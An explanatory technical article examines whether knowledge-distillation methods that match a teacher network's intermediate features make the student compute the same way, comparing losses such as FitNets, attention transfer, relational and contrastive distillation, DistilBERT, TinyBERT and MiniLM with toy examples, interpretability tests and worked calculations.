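# Does matching a teacher's intermediate features make a distilled student compute in the same way?

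## Distillation, matched features and what would count as the same computation

Knowledge distillation trains a small neural network, the student, to imitate a larger network that has already been trained, the teacher. Engineers use it mostly for compression, because the student runs faster, fits on cheaper hardware and often keeps most of the teacher's accuracy. In *Knowledge Distillation and Student-Teacher Learning for Visual Intelligence*, Wang and Yoon (2020) distinguish methods that pass on the teacher's outputs from methods that pass on its internal features, and note that the field has no agreed theory of how knowledge gets from one network to the other. That gap matters most for the feature-based methods, where it is unclear whether a student that reproduces the teacher's internal activity also computes it in the same way.

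### Outputs, features and the projector

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next. The activations between input and output are the network's features. People who work on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, usually call them hidden states.

Output distillation leaves the features alone and trains the student only on what comes out of the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its standard form. A classifier ends in one score per class, the logits $z_i$, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

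$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Hinton and colleagues raise it in both networks during training, which increases the small probabilities that the teacher gives to wrong answers. The teacher is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot, and such differences carry a lot of information. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors after ordinary training and 74 after training that added the teacher's softened probabilities, compared with the teacher's 67. Hinton and colleagues used "knowledge" to mean a mapping from inputs to outputs, so by their definition a student that has the mapping has the knowledge, however it computes it. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) treats the lack of guidance about internal computation as a bottleneck, because the student has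 to learn how to do the task on its own.

Feature matching adds a matching loss, a training term that penalises differences between the student's features and the teacher's. Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014) started this line of work with image classifiers in *FitNets*. They wanted the student's middle layer to predict the teacher's, but ran into a practical problem that a toy example illustrates.

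In a simple example, a teacher receives three numbers and outputs their total. It adds the first two to get a subtotal, then adds the third. Its hidden layer has four units: two hold the subtotal, two hold the third number, and the output layer sums half of each unit's value. For the input (2, 3, 4), the hidden activations are (5, 5, 4, 4) and the output is 9. The student has only three hidden units, so its activations can't be subtracted directly from the teacher's. The matching loss therefore needs a projector, a learned map that uses the student's three activations to predict the teacher's four. Here the projector is a grid of twelve weights. The loss is typically the squared difference between the predicted and actual teacher activations. Engineers train the projector alongside the student and normally discard it afterward.

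### Four claims that look alike

Here are four students for this teacher, all of which give the correct total on every input. The last column shows an intervention in which we run the network on (2, 3, 4) but overwrite the subtotal with 2, its value on (1, 1, 5), and leave the rest of the hidden layer unchanged.

| Network | Hidden units on (2, 3, 4) | Output weights | Output | Output after the swap |
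|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 5, 5, 4, 4 | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 9 | 6 |
| Student A | 9, 9, 9 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 9 | no unit holds the subtotal |
| Student B | 5, 4, 9 | 0, 0, 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Student C | 5, 4, 9 | ½, ½, ½ | 9 | 7.5 |
| Student D | 5, 4, 9 | 1, 1, 0 | 9 | 6 |

The weakest claim about a student is that it gives the same outputs as the teacher, which is true of all four. A stronger claim is that one can decode the teacher's features from the student's. This is false for A, because one cannot infer a subtotal of 5 from a total of 9. It is true for B, C and D, where a projector that copies the first two units (each twice) recovers the teacher's hidden layer exactly. A still stronger claim is that the student uses those features to produce its output. This is false for B, which computes the total directly in its third unit and does not use the subtotal. C uses the subtotal for only half of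 its answer, so the swap moves its output half as far as it moves the teacher's.

Only D satisfies the fourth claim, that corresponding parts of the two networks respond similarly to interventions. From here on, "shared mechanism" means this kind of correspondence. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) uses nearly the same criterion to compare a network with an algorithm. Their states are causally aligned if they respond similarly under interventions.

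B, C and D have identical hidden layers. With the same projector, all three have zero output loss and zero matching loss, so minimizing these losses does not favor D over B or C.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, adopt a working rule that separates B from the others. A pattern of activity counts as representing something if an observer can reliably decode that thing from it and if changing the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way. B's subtotal can be decoded, but changing it does not affect behaviour. It lies in what Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, calls the network's behavioural null space, the directions along which activations can move without affecting what the network does.

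The fourth claim needs a careful definition of "corresponding parts". If a researcher swaps the entire hidden layer, every student passes, including A, because each network then gives its answer to the other input. B also passes if the researcher counts its first and third units, swapped together, as "the part that holds the subtotal". *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be aligned with any algorithm if the map between them is unrestricted. So the correspondence has to be simple, and preferably chosen before the test. For a feature-matched student, the projector is an obvious candidate.

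Some researchers use "mechanism" in a behavioural sense, to mean which attributes of the input a model relies on. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) calls two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input, such as a new background behind an object, leave both models' performance intact. *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* (Wu, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to distillation and states that it abstracts away from how a model implements its predictions. The behavioural notion is useful, particularly for predicting how a student will fail on unfamiliar data, but by this definition students A to D all share the teacher's mechanism.

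### Scoring the similarity of two layers

Researchers often want one number for representational similarity, the agreement between two networks' activations on the same inputs. The usual choice is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for this purpose. Feed the same $n$ inputs to both networks. Write one layer's activations as a matrix $X$ with a row per input and a column per unit, do the same for the other layer to get $Y$, and subtract each column's mean. The product $XX^\top$ is then a table of how similar the first layer makes each pair of inputs, and $YY^\top$ is the same table for the second. Linear CKA compares the tables:

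$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) reads the score as the cosine of the angle between the two tables. It runs from 0 to 1, and the two layers can have different widths, so it needs no projector.

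Because CKA looks only at relations between inputs, it ignores several things:

- rotations and reflections of the activations, including, as Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, point out, any reordering of the units
- uniform scaling, where every activation grows by the same factor
- constant offsets, which the centring removes

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is sensitive to linear maps that stretch some directions more than others. Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately, because an index that ignored every invertible linear map would give the same score to practically any layer with at least as many units as there are test inputs. They also argue that how much the activations vary along different directions is informative, since networks with different random starting weights tend to agree on the directions with the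 most variation.

A learned linear projector can compensate for this kind of stretching, so features that match perfectly through one can still have a CKA below 1. In the toy example, if the three inputs are independent and have equal variance, students B, C and D each have a CKA of about 0.91 with the teacher. Student A scores about 0.75, even though it doesn't hold the subtotal.

### Ablation, activation patching and circuits

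Getting from the second claim to the third and fourth requires intervening on a running network. The bluntest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's activation to see how the output changes. The simplest version sets the activation to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider it slightly more principled to use the average over a dataset, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. Using the average removes what varies between inputs and keeps what is constant, which later layers may depend on. Ablating the first hidden unit has no effect on student B but makes D's totals wrong. Ablation is therefore much better evidence of whether a network uses a feature than of what it uses the feature for.

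Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an activation with the value from another input (many papers call this an interchange intervention), as the swap in the table did. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a language-model example. In the first run, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations. In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher overwrites the activation at one layer and one word position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference. The choice of prompt to patch from determines what the test measures. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would find where the model keeps track of the language, and might miss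 the landmark entirely. Patching from a working run into a broken one tests whether an activation is sufficient for a behaviour, and the reverse tests whether it is necessary. Neither result implies the other, and both hold only for the kind of prompts in the test.

A circuit is a small set of components that together carry out an identifiable task. The standard example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), who studied in *Interpretability in the Wild* how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the answer, "Mary", to 26 attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between word positions. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. When Wang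 and colleagues ablated, or disabled, the copying heads, backup heads that normally do little copied the name instead. Ablation can therefore make an important component look dispensable, and two networks can match in the components they normally use but differ in their backups.

### Two rival answers

One argument that matched students compute like their teachers is that matching many activations on many inputs leaves little room for a different computation. In *Knowledge Distillation from Internal Representations*, Aguilar, Ling and colleagues (2019) compressed BERT, a twelve-layer language model, into six layers by matching attention patterns and a summary vector at every student layer. They write that this lets the student "internally behave as the teacher". In their view, matching only output probabilities doesn't guarantee this, and matching a single layer mainly acts as a regulariser,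 which reduces overfitting.

The arithmetic supports their view. Their tasks have two possible answers, so output distillation supplies two probabilities per example, while the summary vectors at six layers supply 6 × 768 = 4,608 numbers, before counting any attention patterns. Also, if the student matches the teacher at two layers, the computation between those layers must turn the same values into the same results, at least on the training inputs. But the evidence from Aguilar and colleagues is task performance, which bears on the first of the four claims. On a paraphrase test, for instance, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) rose from 75.7 with outputs alone to 81.4 with both matching terms.

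Theory also gives this answer some support. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, prove conditions under which similar representations correspond to a shared algorithm. They tested their measure on the Mary-and-John task, which earlier circuit studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models solve with different circuits. The measure was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. However, their method compares whole sets of variants of each model, and it makes the variants by altering components that interventions have already shown to be outside the circuit. A matching loss has no such causal information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity on every task derived from the input, but this concerns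 what a reader could extract from the features, so Student B's features would pass.

The other answer is that a matching loss constrains values at a few points but not how the network produces or uses them. In one FitNets experiment, the student's eleventh layer learned to match the teacher's second, so the steps leading to the matched values can hardly have been the same. On how the values are used, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OPMD*, trained a projector to map a teacher's hidden states as close as possible to a student's, then overwrote the student's states with the result. This could severely disrupt the student's generated text, whereas a projector trained to improve the student's task performance gave large gains in maths accuracy. The result shows that a student cannot necessarily use states that are close to its own. But this student had not been trained to match the teacher,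 so the test does not show that matched students compute differently.

Lampinen and colleagues trained a small network to output an easy feature of its input and a hard one, and it learned both perfectly. In its last hidden layer, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. A student could presumably eliminate most of the squared error in matching such a layer and still get the hard feature wrong.

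Much of the disagreement depends on how much spare capacity the student has. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with almost arbitrary hidden representations, but that the range of possible representations shrinks sharply once the network has to tolerate noise in its weights. In the toy example, removing the student's third hidden unit similarly makes B and C impossible. If a linear projector can recover both the subtotal and the third number from two units, the output has to be built from those two quantities, just as in the teacher. Real students are usually narrower than their teachers, which favours the first answer. But they match the teacher's features only approximately and often at only a few layers, and they may have hundreds of units for a task that needs a handful.

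## What each feature-matching loss asks of the student

Training pushes a student to match its teacher only in what the loss measures. The main feature-matching losses, which date from 2014 to 2020, measure quite different things. Some compare the two networks' activations number by number, and others compare only the distances between images in each network's feature space. In the formulas below, $t_i$ is the teacher's feature vector for input $i$ at the matched layer, and $s_i$ is the student's.

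A loss computed from a layer's features does not depend on the weights after that layer. All of these losses share this gap, which students B, C and D illustrated, though the attention scores that some language-model recipes match are a partial exception.

### FitNets: predicting the teacher's layer

Romero and colleagues call the teacher's middle layer the hint and the student's the guided layer. For each image, the loss is

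$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hint}} = \tfrac12\,\lVert t_i - r(s_i)\rVert^2$$

where $r$, the regressor, is the projector. It applies learned weights and then the same non-linearity as the teacher's layer.

Each layer in an image network is a stack of grids called channels, and each channel records how strongly one pattern appears at each location. A regressor that linked every student activation to every teacher activation would need about 41 million weights for two 8 × 8 layers with 100 channels each. Romero and colleagues use a convolutional regressor, which predicts the teacher's activations at each location from the student's activations in roughly the same region of the image. In this example it needs 10,000 weights and can mix channels freely, but it can't move information across the image.

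The loss does not penalize changes to the student's features that the regressor can undo. It also does not penalize extra activity that the regressor gives no weight to, such as activity in the third hidden unit of students B, C and D.

Romero and colleagues train the student in two stages and use the matching loss only in the first, when they train the regressor and the student's layers up to the guided layer. They then train the whole student on the correct labels and the teacher's softened outputs. Nothing in this second stage keeps the guided layer close to the teacher's, so the finished student may predict the teacher's features less well than it did after the first stage.

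FitNets makes modest claims for hints, describing them as a form of regularisation and as the first step of a curriculum in which the student learns intermediate concepts before the full task. Hints made thin, very deep students easier to train. When the first half of the network was trained on class labels instead, the student failed to learn in the second stage. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the student reached 91.61% accuracy with about 2.5 million parameters, against 90.18% for a teacher with about 9 million. Because the student was more accurate, it must have answered differently from its teacher on at least some images, so it does not fully satisfy even the weakest of the four claims, that the outputs are the same.

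### Attention transfer: where the activity is

Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, keep the spatial layout and discard the channels. At each location they square the activations and add them up across channels, which gives a single map $q$ of how active the layer is in each part of the image. They call this map attention, though it is unrelated to the attention heads of transformers. The loss compares the two maps after scaling each to length 1:

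$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AT}} = \left\lVert \frac{q^S}{\lVert q^S\rVert_2} - \frac{q^T}{\lVert q^T\rVert_2}\right\rVert_2$$

The loss usually compares the student's and teacher's maps at the end of each major group of layers. Each map has one number per location, regardless of the number of channels, so the method needs no projector.

The sum of squares at each location is the squared length of the channel vector there, so the student can rotate the vector in any way without changing the sum, and can even use a different rotation at each location. If the teacher responds strongly to a wolf's face, the student has to be active in the same place, but its activity there could represent something else.

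Zagoruyko and Komodakis describe the method as showing the student where the teacher looks. The method assumes, as they acknowledge, that the size of a unit's activation indicates how important the unit is for that input. They found some support for this in the middle layers, where the maps peak on informative regions such as eyes and wheels, and stronger networks have peaks that weaker ones lack. But a unit can be very active without affecting the output, like the subtotal in student B.

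They also found that matching the maps gave lower error than matching the full activations for all four teacher–student pairs on CIFAR-10. In one pair, the student's error fell from 8.77% to 7.93% with maps, 8.51% with full activations, and 7.41% with ordinary output distillation. Training the student to copy more of the teacher's activity did not make it more accurate, so accuracy is a poor guide to how closely a student imitates its teacher internally.

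A second version of the method matches gradients instead of activity. For each pixel, it compares how much a small change would affect the teacher's error and the student's. This is closer to a causal requirement because it constrains how the student responds to changes. However, the changes are all to the input, and two networks can be equally sensitive to a pixel through different internal computations.

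### Distances, angles and similarities between examples

Park, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Relational Knowledge Distillation*, stop comparing the two networks one example at a time. They take pairs of examples from a training batch and measure the distance between their features in each network:

$$\psi_D(t_i,t_j) = \frac{1}{\mu}\lVert t_i - t_j\rVert_2$$

Here $\mu$ is the average distance in the batch, calculated separately for teacher and student, so that only relative distances matter. A second loss takes three examples at a time and compares the cosine of the angle they form in the teacher with the cosine in the student. Both losses use the Huber loss, which penalises small errors quadratically and large ones linearly. Distances and angles are single numbers whatever the width of the layer, so no projector is needed. The student can rotate, reflect, shift or uniformly scale its features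 without changing either loss.

Park and colleagues make the strong claim that a network's knowledge is in the relations between its representations. They borrow this idea from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who held that a sign gets its meaning from its relations to other signs. They accept that the losses are not enough on their own where individual values matter, as in a classifier's final probabilities.

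Park and colleagues' best result suggests that the student did not simply copy those relations. They tested image retrieval, in which a network is given a picture of a car and must find another of the same model by picking the image with the nearest embedding, the feature vector at the network's final layer. The teacher succeeded 77.17% of the time, and a student trained on the teacher's distances and angles, with no loss on the labels, succeeded 82.50%. Retrieval depends only on which embeddings are nearest, so a student with the same relative distances would have scored the same as the teacher. Some of the difference may come from the student's earlier training on a large image collection.

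Tung and Mori (2019), in *Similarity-Preserving Knowledge Distillation*, use a table of similarities instead. They flatten the activations for each image into one long row, stack the $b$ rows of a batch into a matrix $Q$, and compute $QQ^\top$, much as CKA does. After scaling each row of this table to length 1 to get $G$, they compare the two networks' tables:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SP}} = \frac{1}{b^2}\lVert G_T - G_S\rVert_F^2$$

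Unlike CKA, the similarity-preserving loss normalises the similarity table row by row and does not centre the features first. Adding a constant to all the student's features therefore changes this loss, but does not change the distances that Park and colleagues use.

Tung and Mori match the last convolutional layer because they found that adding earlier layers brought no improvement. They say the student need only preserve similarities within its own representation space, not mimic the teacher's, and they point out that rotating the teacher's space makes no difference. Because each row combines channels and locations, the student could also consistently store information at different locations from the teacher, which attention transfer would penalise.

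Their tables also show that two ordinary trained networks, one with 0.2 million parameters and one with 2.2 million, already share the same block pattern, with high similarity between images of the same class and low similarity between images of different classes. Any network that learns to classify these images well will probably produce a similar pattern. A low loss is therefore weak evidence of inheritance unless a student trained without the teacher has a clearly higher loss.

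### Contrastive distillation: recognising the matching pair

Tian, Krishnan and Isola (2019), in *Contrastive Representation Distillation*, turn matching into a recognition task. Given one feature vector from the teacher and one from the student, the task is to tell whether they came from the same image. Both networks get a learned linear head, $g^T$ and $g^S$, whose output Tian and colleagues scale to length 1. The estimated probability of a match is

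$$h(t,s) = \frac{e^{\,g^T(t)\cdot g^S(s)/\tau}}{e^{\,g^T(t)\cdot g^S(s)/\tau} + N/M}$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature, $N$ is the number of wrong pairs for each right one, and $M$ is the number of training images. Training raises $h$ for the right pair and lowers it for the wrong ones. Since a large $N$ helps, a memory buffer stores features from earlier batches to supply wrong partners cheaply. The method uses the penultimate layer, just before the class scores.

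Tian and colleagues prove that this training increases a lower bound on the mutual information between the two networks' features, which is how much one tells you about the other:

$$I(T;S) \ge \log N + \mathbb{E}\,[\log h^*(T,S)]$$

The contrastive loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the teacher's and student's features. The bound is $\log N$ plus the average of $\log h^*$ over matching pairs, where $N$ is the number of wrong pairs for each matching pair and $h^*$ is the best possible estimate of the probability that a pair matches. "Contrastive Representation Distillation" conjectures that the method works well because it better transfers all the information in the teacher's representation, but the bound can't establish that much. Because $h^*$ is a probability, $\log h^*$ is at most zero and the bound never exceeds $\log N$. With 1,000 wrong pairs, that is about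 10 bits, enough to pick out one image from a thousand but far less than a teacher's feature vector can hold in its hundreds of numbers. Mutual information also stays the same under any reversible recoding, however complicated, so a high value doesn't imply that the two networks store information in the same form.

*Discriminative and Consistent Representation Distillation* (2024) points out that the contrastive term pulls each student vector towards its matching teacher vector but does not constrain the pattern of similarities between non-matching vectors. The paper adds a second term that pushes the table of teacher–student similarities to be symmetric.

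Tian and colleagues compared many of these methods on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. For one pair of similar networks, the teacher scored 75.61%, and the student scored:

| Training method | Student accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 73.26 |
| Relational distillation | 73.35 |
| FitNets | 73.58 |
| Similarity-preserving | 73.83 |
| Attention transfer | 74.08 |
| Output distillation | 74.92 |
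| Contrastive distillation | 75.48 |

Matching intermediate layers can lower a student's accuracy when its architecture differs from the teacher's. A small MobileNetV2 scored 64.6% without a teacher. With a VGG teacher, which has a different design, it scored 64.14% with FitNets and 59.40% with attention transfer. Tian and colleagues suggest that different architectures have their own "solution paths" from input to output, and that forcing intermediate layers to match may conflict with them. If so, a matching loss pushes the student away from how it would otherwise compute. But accuracy could also have dropped because those particular layers were a bad pair.

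They also froze the trained networks and fitted a linear classifier to each network's features on a new dataset, STL-10. The classifier reached 72.2% accuracy with features from a student trained on both the contrastive and output losses, and 68.6% with the teacher's. So on these images, the student's features were not just a compressed copy of the teacher's.

### DistilBERT: the same coordinates from the start

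At each layer, a language model has one hidden-state vector for each word or piece of a word. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, cut BERT from twelve layers to six but kept the width of 768. They trained the student on three terms: the teacher's softened predictions, BERT's usual task of guessing masked words, and a cosine loss on the hidden states. For a matching pair of vectors the cosine loss is

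$$\mathcal{L}_{\cos} = 1 - \frac{s_i\cdot t_i}{\lVert s_i\rVert\,\lVert t_i\rVert}$$

DistilBERT's cosine loss ignores only the length of each vector. The student and teacher have equal widths and there is no projector, so the student's 768 numbers have to line up with the teacher's one by one. This makes it the strictest of the losses about coordinates. The requirement is reasonable for DistilBERT because the student starts as a copy of every second layer of the teacher and so has the teacher's coordinates from the beginning, but it would be odd for a randomly initialised network.

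Sanh and colleagues claim only that the term is beneficial and tends to align the directions of the student's and teacher's hidden states. They write "hidden states" without specifying a layer, whereas *MiniLM* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2020) lists the target as the output of the embedding layer, which turns words into vectors before the first transformer layer.

They removed each ingredient in turn and measured the change in the average score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks:

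| Change | Effect on GLUE score |
|---|---|
| Without the masked-word loss | −0.31 |
| Without the cosine loss | −1.46 |
| Without the teacher's predictions | −2.96 |
| Random starting weights instead of the teacher's | −3.69 |

The weights DistilBERT copied from BERT mattered more than any of its losses. This makes DistilBERT harder to use as evidence about feature matching, because any mechanisms it shares with BERT may have come from the copied weights.

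### TinyBERT: hidden states plus attention scores

Jiao, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *TinyBERT*, wanted a student that was narrower as well as shallower. Their smallest model has four layers of width 312, and each layer matches every third layer of BERT. The hidden-state loss is the FitNets idea with a purely linear projector:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hidn}} = \mathrm{MSE}(H^S W_h,\; H^T)$$

$H^S$ and $H^T$ hold the student's and teacher's hidden states for one text, with a row per word. The loss is the mean squared error (MSE) between $H^S W_h$ and $H^T$, where $W_h$ is a learned 312 × 768 matrix. Since $W_h$ has only 312 inputs, its predictions can cover at most 312 of the teacher's 768 directions. The loss is lowest when these are the directions with the most variance, which may not be the ones that most affect the teacher's output. A similar loss with its own matrix matches the embeddings.

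The other main term concerns attention. In each attention head, every word gets a query, a key and a value, all computed from the hidden states of the layer below. The score between two words is the dot product of one word's query and the other's key, divided by a constant. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head uses the weights to average the values. Jiao and colleagues match the raw scores $A$, head by head:

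$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{k=1}^{h} \mathrm{MSE}(A^S_k,\; A^T_k)$$

In the paper's experiments, matching raw attention scores led to faster training and better results than matching the softmax weights. The score tables are the same size in both networks, so matching them requires no projector, but the student must have as many heads as the teacher (twelve here).

The attention-matching loss partly avoids the gap that the other losses share, because it constrains a step of the computation as well as its result. Attention scores depend on how the next set of weights transforms the hidden states, so matching them requires each student head to attend to the same words as its counterpart in the teacher. The loss doesn't constrain what the head copies from those words. In the Mary-and-John task, a student head could attend to "Mary" exactly as the teacher's head does and pass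 on nothing that identifies her. The student can also recode its queries in any reversible linear way, as long as it changes the keys to compensate.

Jiao and colleagues say that attention matching transfers linguistic knowledge, including syntax and which words refer to the same thing. Removing it lowered the average on four GLUE tests from 75.6 to 71.0, compared with 72.9 when they removed the hidden-state loss. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical, the score fell from 50.8 to 41.1. The drop fits their explanation, but a higher CoLA score doesn't show that the student's attention heads do the same jobs as the teacher's.

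Removing both losses lowered the average to 56.3. Jiao and colleagues attribute this to poor initialisation, because without these losses nothing trains the transformer layers during the first, general stage. As with FitNets, the final stage of training uses only the teacher's predictions, so the student's hidden states can drift away from the teacher's.

### MiniLM: one layer of attention

Wang and colleagues match only the last layer in MiniLM, which avoids having to decide which student layer should follow which teacher layer. They compare the softmax attention weights, and add a comparison of the values:

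$$\mathrm{VR} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{VV^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Each row of $V$ is one word's value vector, and $d$ is the length of those vectors. This is close to Tung and Mori's table of similarities, but it compares words in a text instead of images in a batch. The student can rotate its value vectors freely but has to keep the relations between them. This partly closes the gap that TinyBERT leaves about what heads copy. There is no projector, and the student can have any width.

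MiniLM makes the student match the teacher's self-attention in only one layer, though the paper calls this deep mimicry. The earlier layers can do anything that leads to the right attention pattern and values in that layer. This looser requirement did not hurt performance. Among six-layer students, before any task-specific distillation, MiniLM averaged 80.4 on eight language tasks, compared with 79.1 for TinyBERT and 75.2 for DistilBERT. The teacher averaged 81.5.

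A follow-up, *MiniLMv2* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2020), loosened the requirement further by matching relations among queries, among keys and among values, so that the student can have a different number of heads from the teacher. This is convenient for engineers, but it removes the one-to-one pairing of heads, which would have provided the most obvious candidates for corresponding parts in a test of shared mechanism.

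### One batch, rotated and stretched

A batch of three examples shows how these losses differ. Suppose the teacher and student each have two features, and the student starts as a copy of the teacher. We can then either rotate the student's features by about 53 degrees, turning $(x, y)$ into $(0.6x - 0.8y,\; 0.8x + 0.6y)$, or double its first feature.

| Example | Teacher | Rotated student | Stretched student |
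|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 0) | (3, 4) | (10, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 5) | (−4, 3) | (0, 5) |
| 3 | (5, 5) | (−1, 7) | (10, 5) |

After the rotation, the squared error without a projector rises from 0 to ½(2² + 4²) = 10 for the first example. The other two examples contribute 10 and 20, for a total of 40. The cosine between the teacher's vector and the rotated student's is 0.6 in every case, so DistilBERT's loss is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

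The rotation preserves distances and dot products between examples. Examples 1 and 3 are 5 apart in the teacher and √(4² + 3²) = 5 apart in the rotated student. Their dot product is 25 in the teacher and −3 + 28 = 25 in the student. The same holds for the other pairs, so the relational and similarity-preserving losses stay at zero. For attention transfer, the three vectors can be treated as three locations in one image. Their squared lengths are 25, 25 and 50 before and after the rotation, so the attention map is also unchanged.

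A learned projector also brings the loss back to zero, by learning to rotate the features back. This assumes that it has finished adapting, which takes time in real training. The stretch is where projectors and relations part ways:

| Loss | After rotation | After stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, no projector | 40 | 25 |
| Squared error, projector refitted (FitNets, TinyBERT) | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine, averaged (DistilBERT) | 0.4 | 0.02 |
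| Activity map (attention transfer) | 0 | 0.33 |
| Pairwise distances, each pair counted once | 0 | 0.08 |
| Similarity matrix | 0 | 0.01 |

The sizes can be compared only within a row. A projector can halve the first feature as easily as it can undo a rotation. But in the stretched student, examples 2 and 3 are twice as far apart as examples 1 and 3, whereas the two distances are equal in the teacher. The contrastive loss behaves like the projector losses because its student head can undo either change. The loss doesn't reach zero, but refitting the head restores its earlier value.

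The two groups also differ in how they treat extra activity. A projector can drop the third hidden unit of students B, C and D, but that unit affects the similarities between inputs, so their similarity-preserving loss is above zero. Setting the unit to zero makes each entry of a student's similarity table half the teacher's, and scaling the rows then makes the tables identical. Only D still works without the unit, so an exact match of similarities would favour D, the student that shares the teacher's mechanism.

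A near match is not enough, though. Suppose the third unit holds a hundredth of the total and has an output weight of 100, with the other two weights at zero. This student computes like B and does not use the subtotal. Yet for the input (2, 3, 4), the example's similarity to itself is 41.0081 instead of 41, a difference that would hardly affect training.

### The recipes today

Engineers still use these losses, often with few changes. *GoiBERT* (2026) compresses a twelve-layer Vietnamese model by matching hidden states and attention. Its ten-layer version skips the teacher's third and ninth layers, so at two points one student layer has to reproduce the combined effect of two teacher layers. Even if every student layer matched perfectly, the student would follow a different sequence of steps at those points. A narrower twelve-layer version pairs the layers one to one and starts with the teacher's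 word embeddings reduced from 768 to 512 dimensions.

*LEAF* (2025), on compressing text-embedding models, implements TinyBERT's hidden-state and attention losses and notes that they still require the teacher and student to have the same number of attention heads. *Multi-modal Knowledge Decomposition based Online Distillation for Biomarker Prediction in Breast Cancer Histopathology* (2025) uses the similarity-preserving loss to train a model that reads tissue images. *Representational Difference Distillation* (2026) builds on the code and trained teachers that Tian and colleagues released. *Delving Deep into Semantic Relation Distillation* (2025) describes Park and colleagues' distance and angle losses among relation-based methods, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) treats similarity-based distillation as a separate family from output and feature distillation.

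The table below compares the original version of each loss. None of them constrains how the student's later layers use the matched features, so the last column omits that freedom.

| Method | Target | Projector | Freedoms left to the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| FitNets | Activations of a middle layer | Learned, on the student | Any mixing of channels that the regressor can undo; extra activity; drift in the second stage |
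| Attention transfer | Total squared activity at each location, at several depths | None | Which channels are active; a separate rotation at each location; overall scale |
| Relational distillation | Distances and angles between examples, at the final embedding in the retrieval tests | None | Rotation, reflection, shift, uniform scale |
| Similarity-preserving distillation | Similarity matrix of a batch, at the last convolutional layer | None | Rotation across channels and locations, reflection, uniform scale |
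| Contrastive distillation | Whether two vectors come from the same input, at the penultimate layer | Learned, on both networks | Whatever the heads can undo or drop; similarities between non-partners |
| DistilBERT | Direction of hidden states | None; equal widths | Length of each vector |
| TinyBERT | Embeddings, and hidden states and attention scores at every third teacher layer | Learned for hidden states and embeddings; none for scores | Linear mixing of hidden states; teacher directions beyond the student's width; what heads copy; drift in the final stage |
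| MiniLM | Attention weights and value relations of the last layer | None | All earlier layers; rotation of the values; matched recoding of queries and keys |

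## What a small matching loss proves in theory

The easiest case to analyse, and a very common one, is squared error through a linear projector, as in TinyBERT. Collect the student's features for $n$ training inputs in a matrix $S$, with one row per input and $d_s$ columns, and the teacher's in a matrix $T$ with $d_t$ columns. The projector is a $d_s \times d_t$ matrix $W$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\lVert T - SW\rVert_F^2$$

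This loss is a sum of squares, so it is zero only if $t_i = W^\top s_i$ for every training input $i$. Conversely, if some matrix $W$ satisfies these equations, using it as the projector gives zero loss. So zero loss means exactly that the second of the four claims from the toy example holds on the training inputs, where one can linearly decode the teacher's features from the student's.

If the matching loss is zero, the first part of the student, followed by the projector, can replace the first part of the teacher on every training input. The teacher's remaining layers would receive the same features as before and give exactly the same output. But the finished student uses its own remaining layers, which the matching loss does not constrain.

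Even the hybrid can fail badly if the matching loss is small but not zero. Suppose a teacher outputs the sum of three inputs, using a single unit that holds a hundredth of the sum and has an output weight of 100. If the inputs are independent and each has a variance of 1, the sum has a variance of 3 and the unit has a variance of 0.0003. A student that kept this unit constant at its mean would add only 0.0003 to its matching loss, but the hybrid's mean squared output error would be 3.

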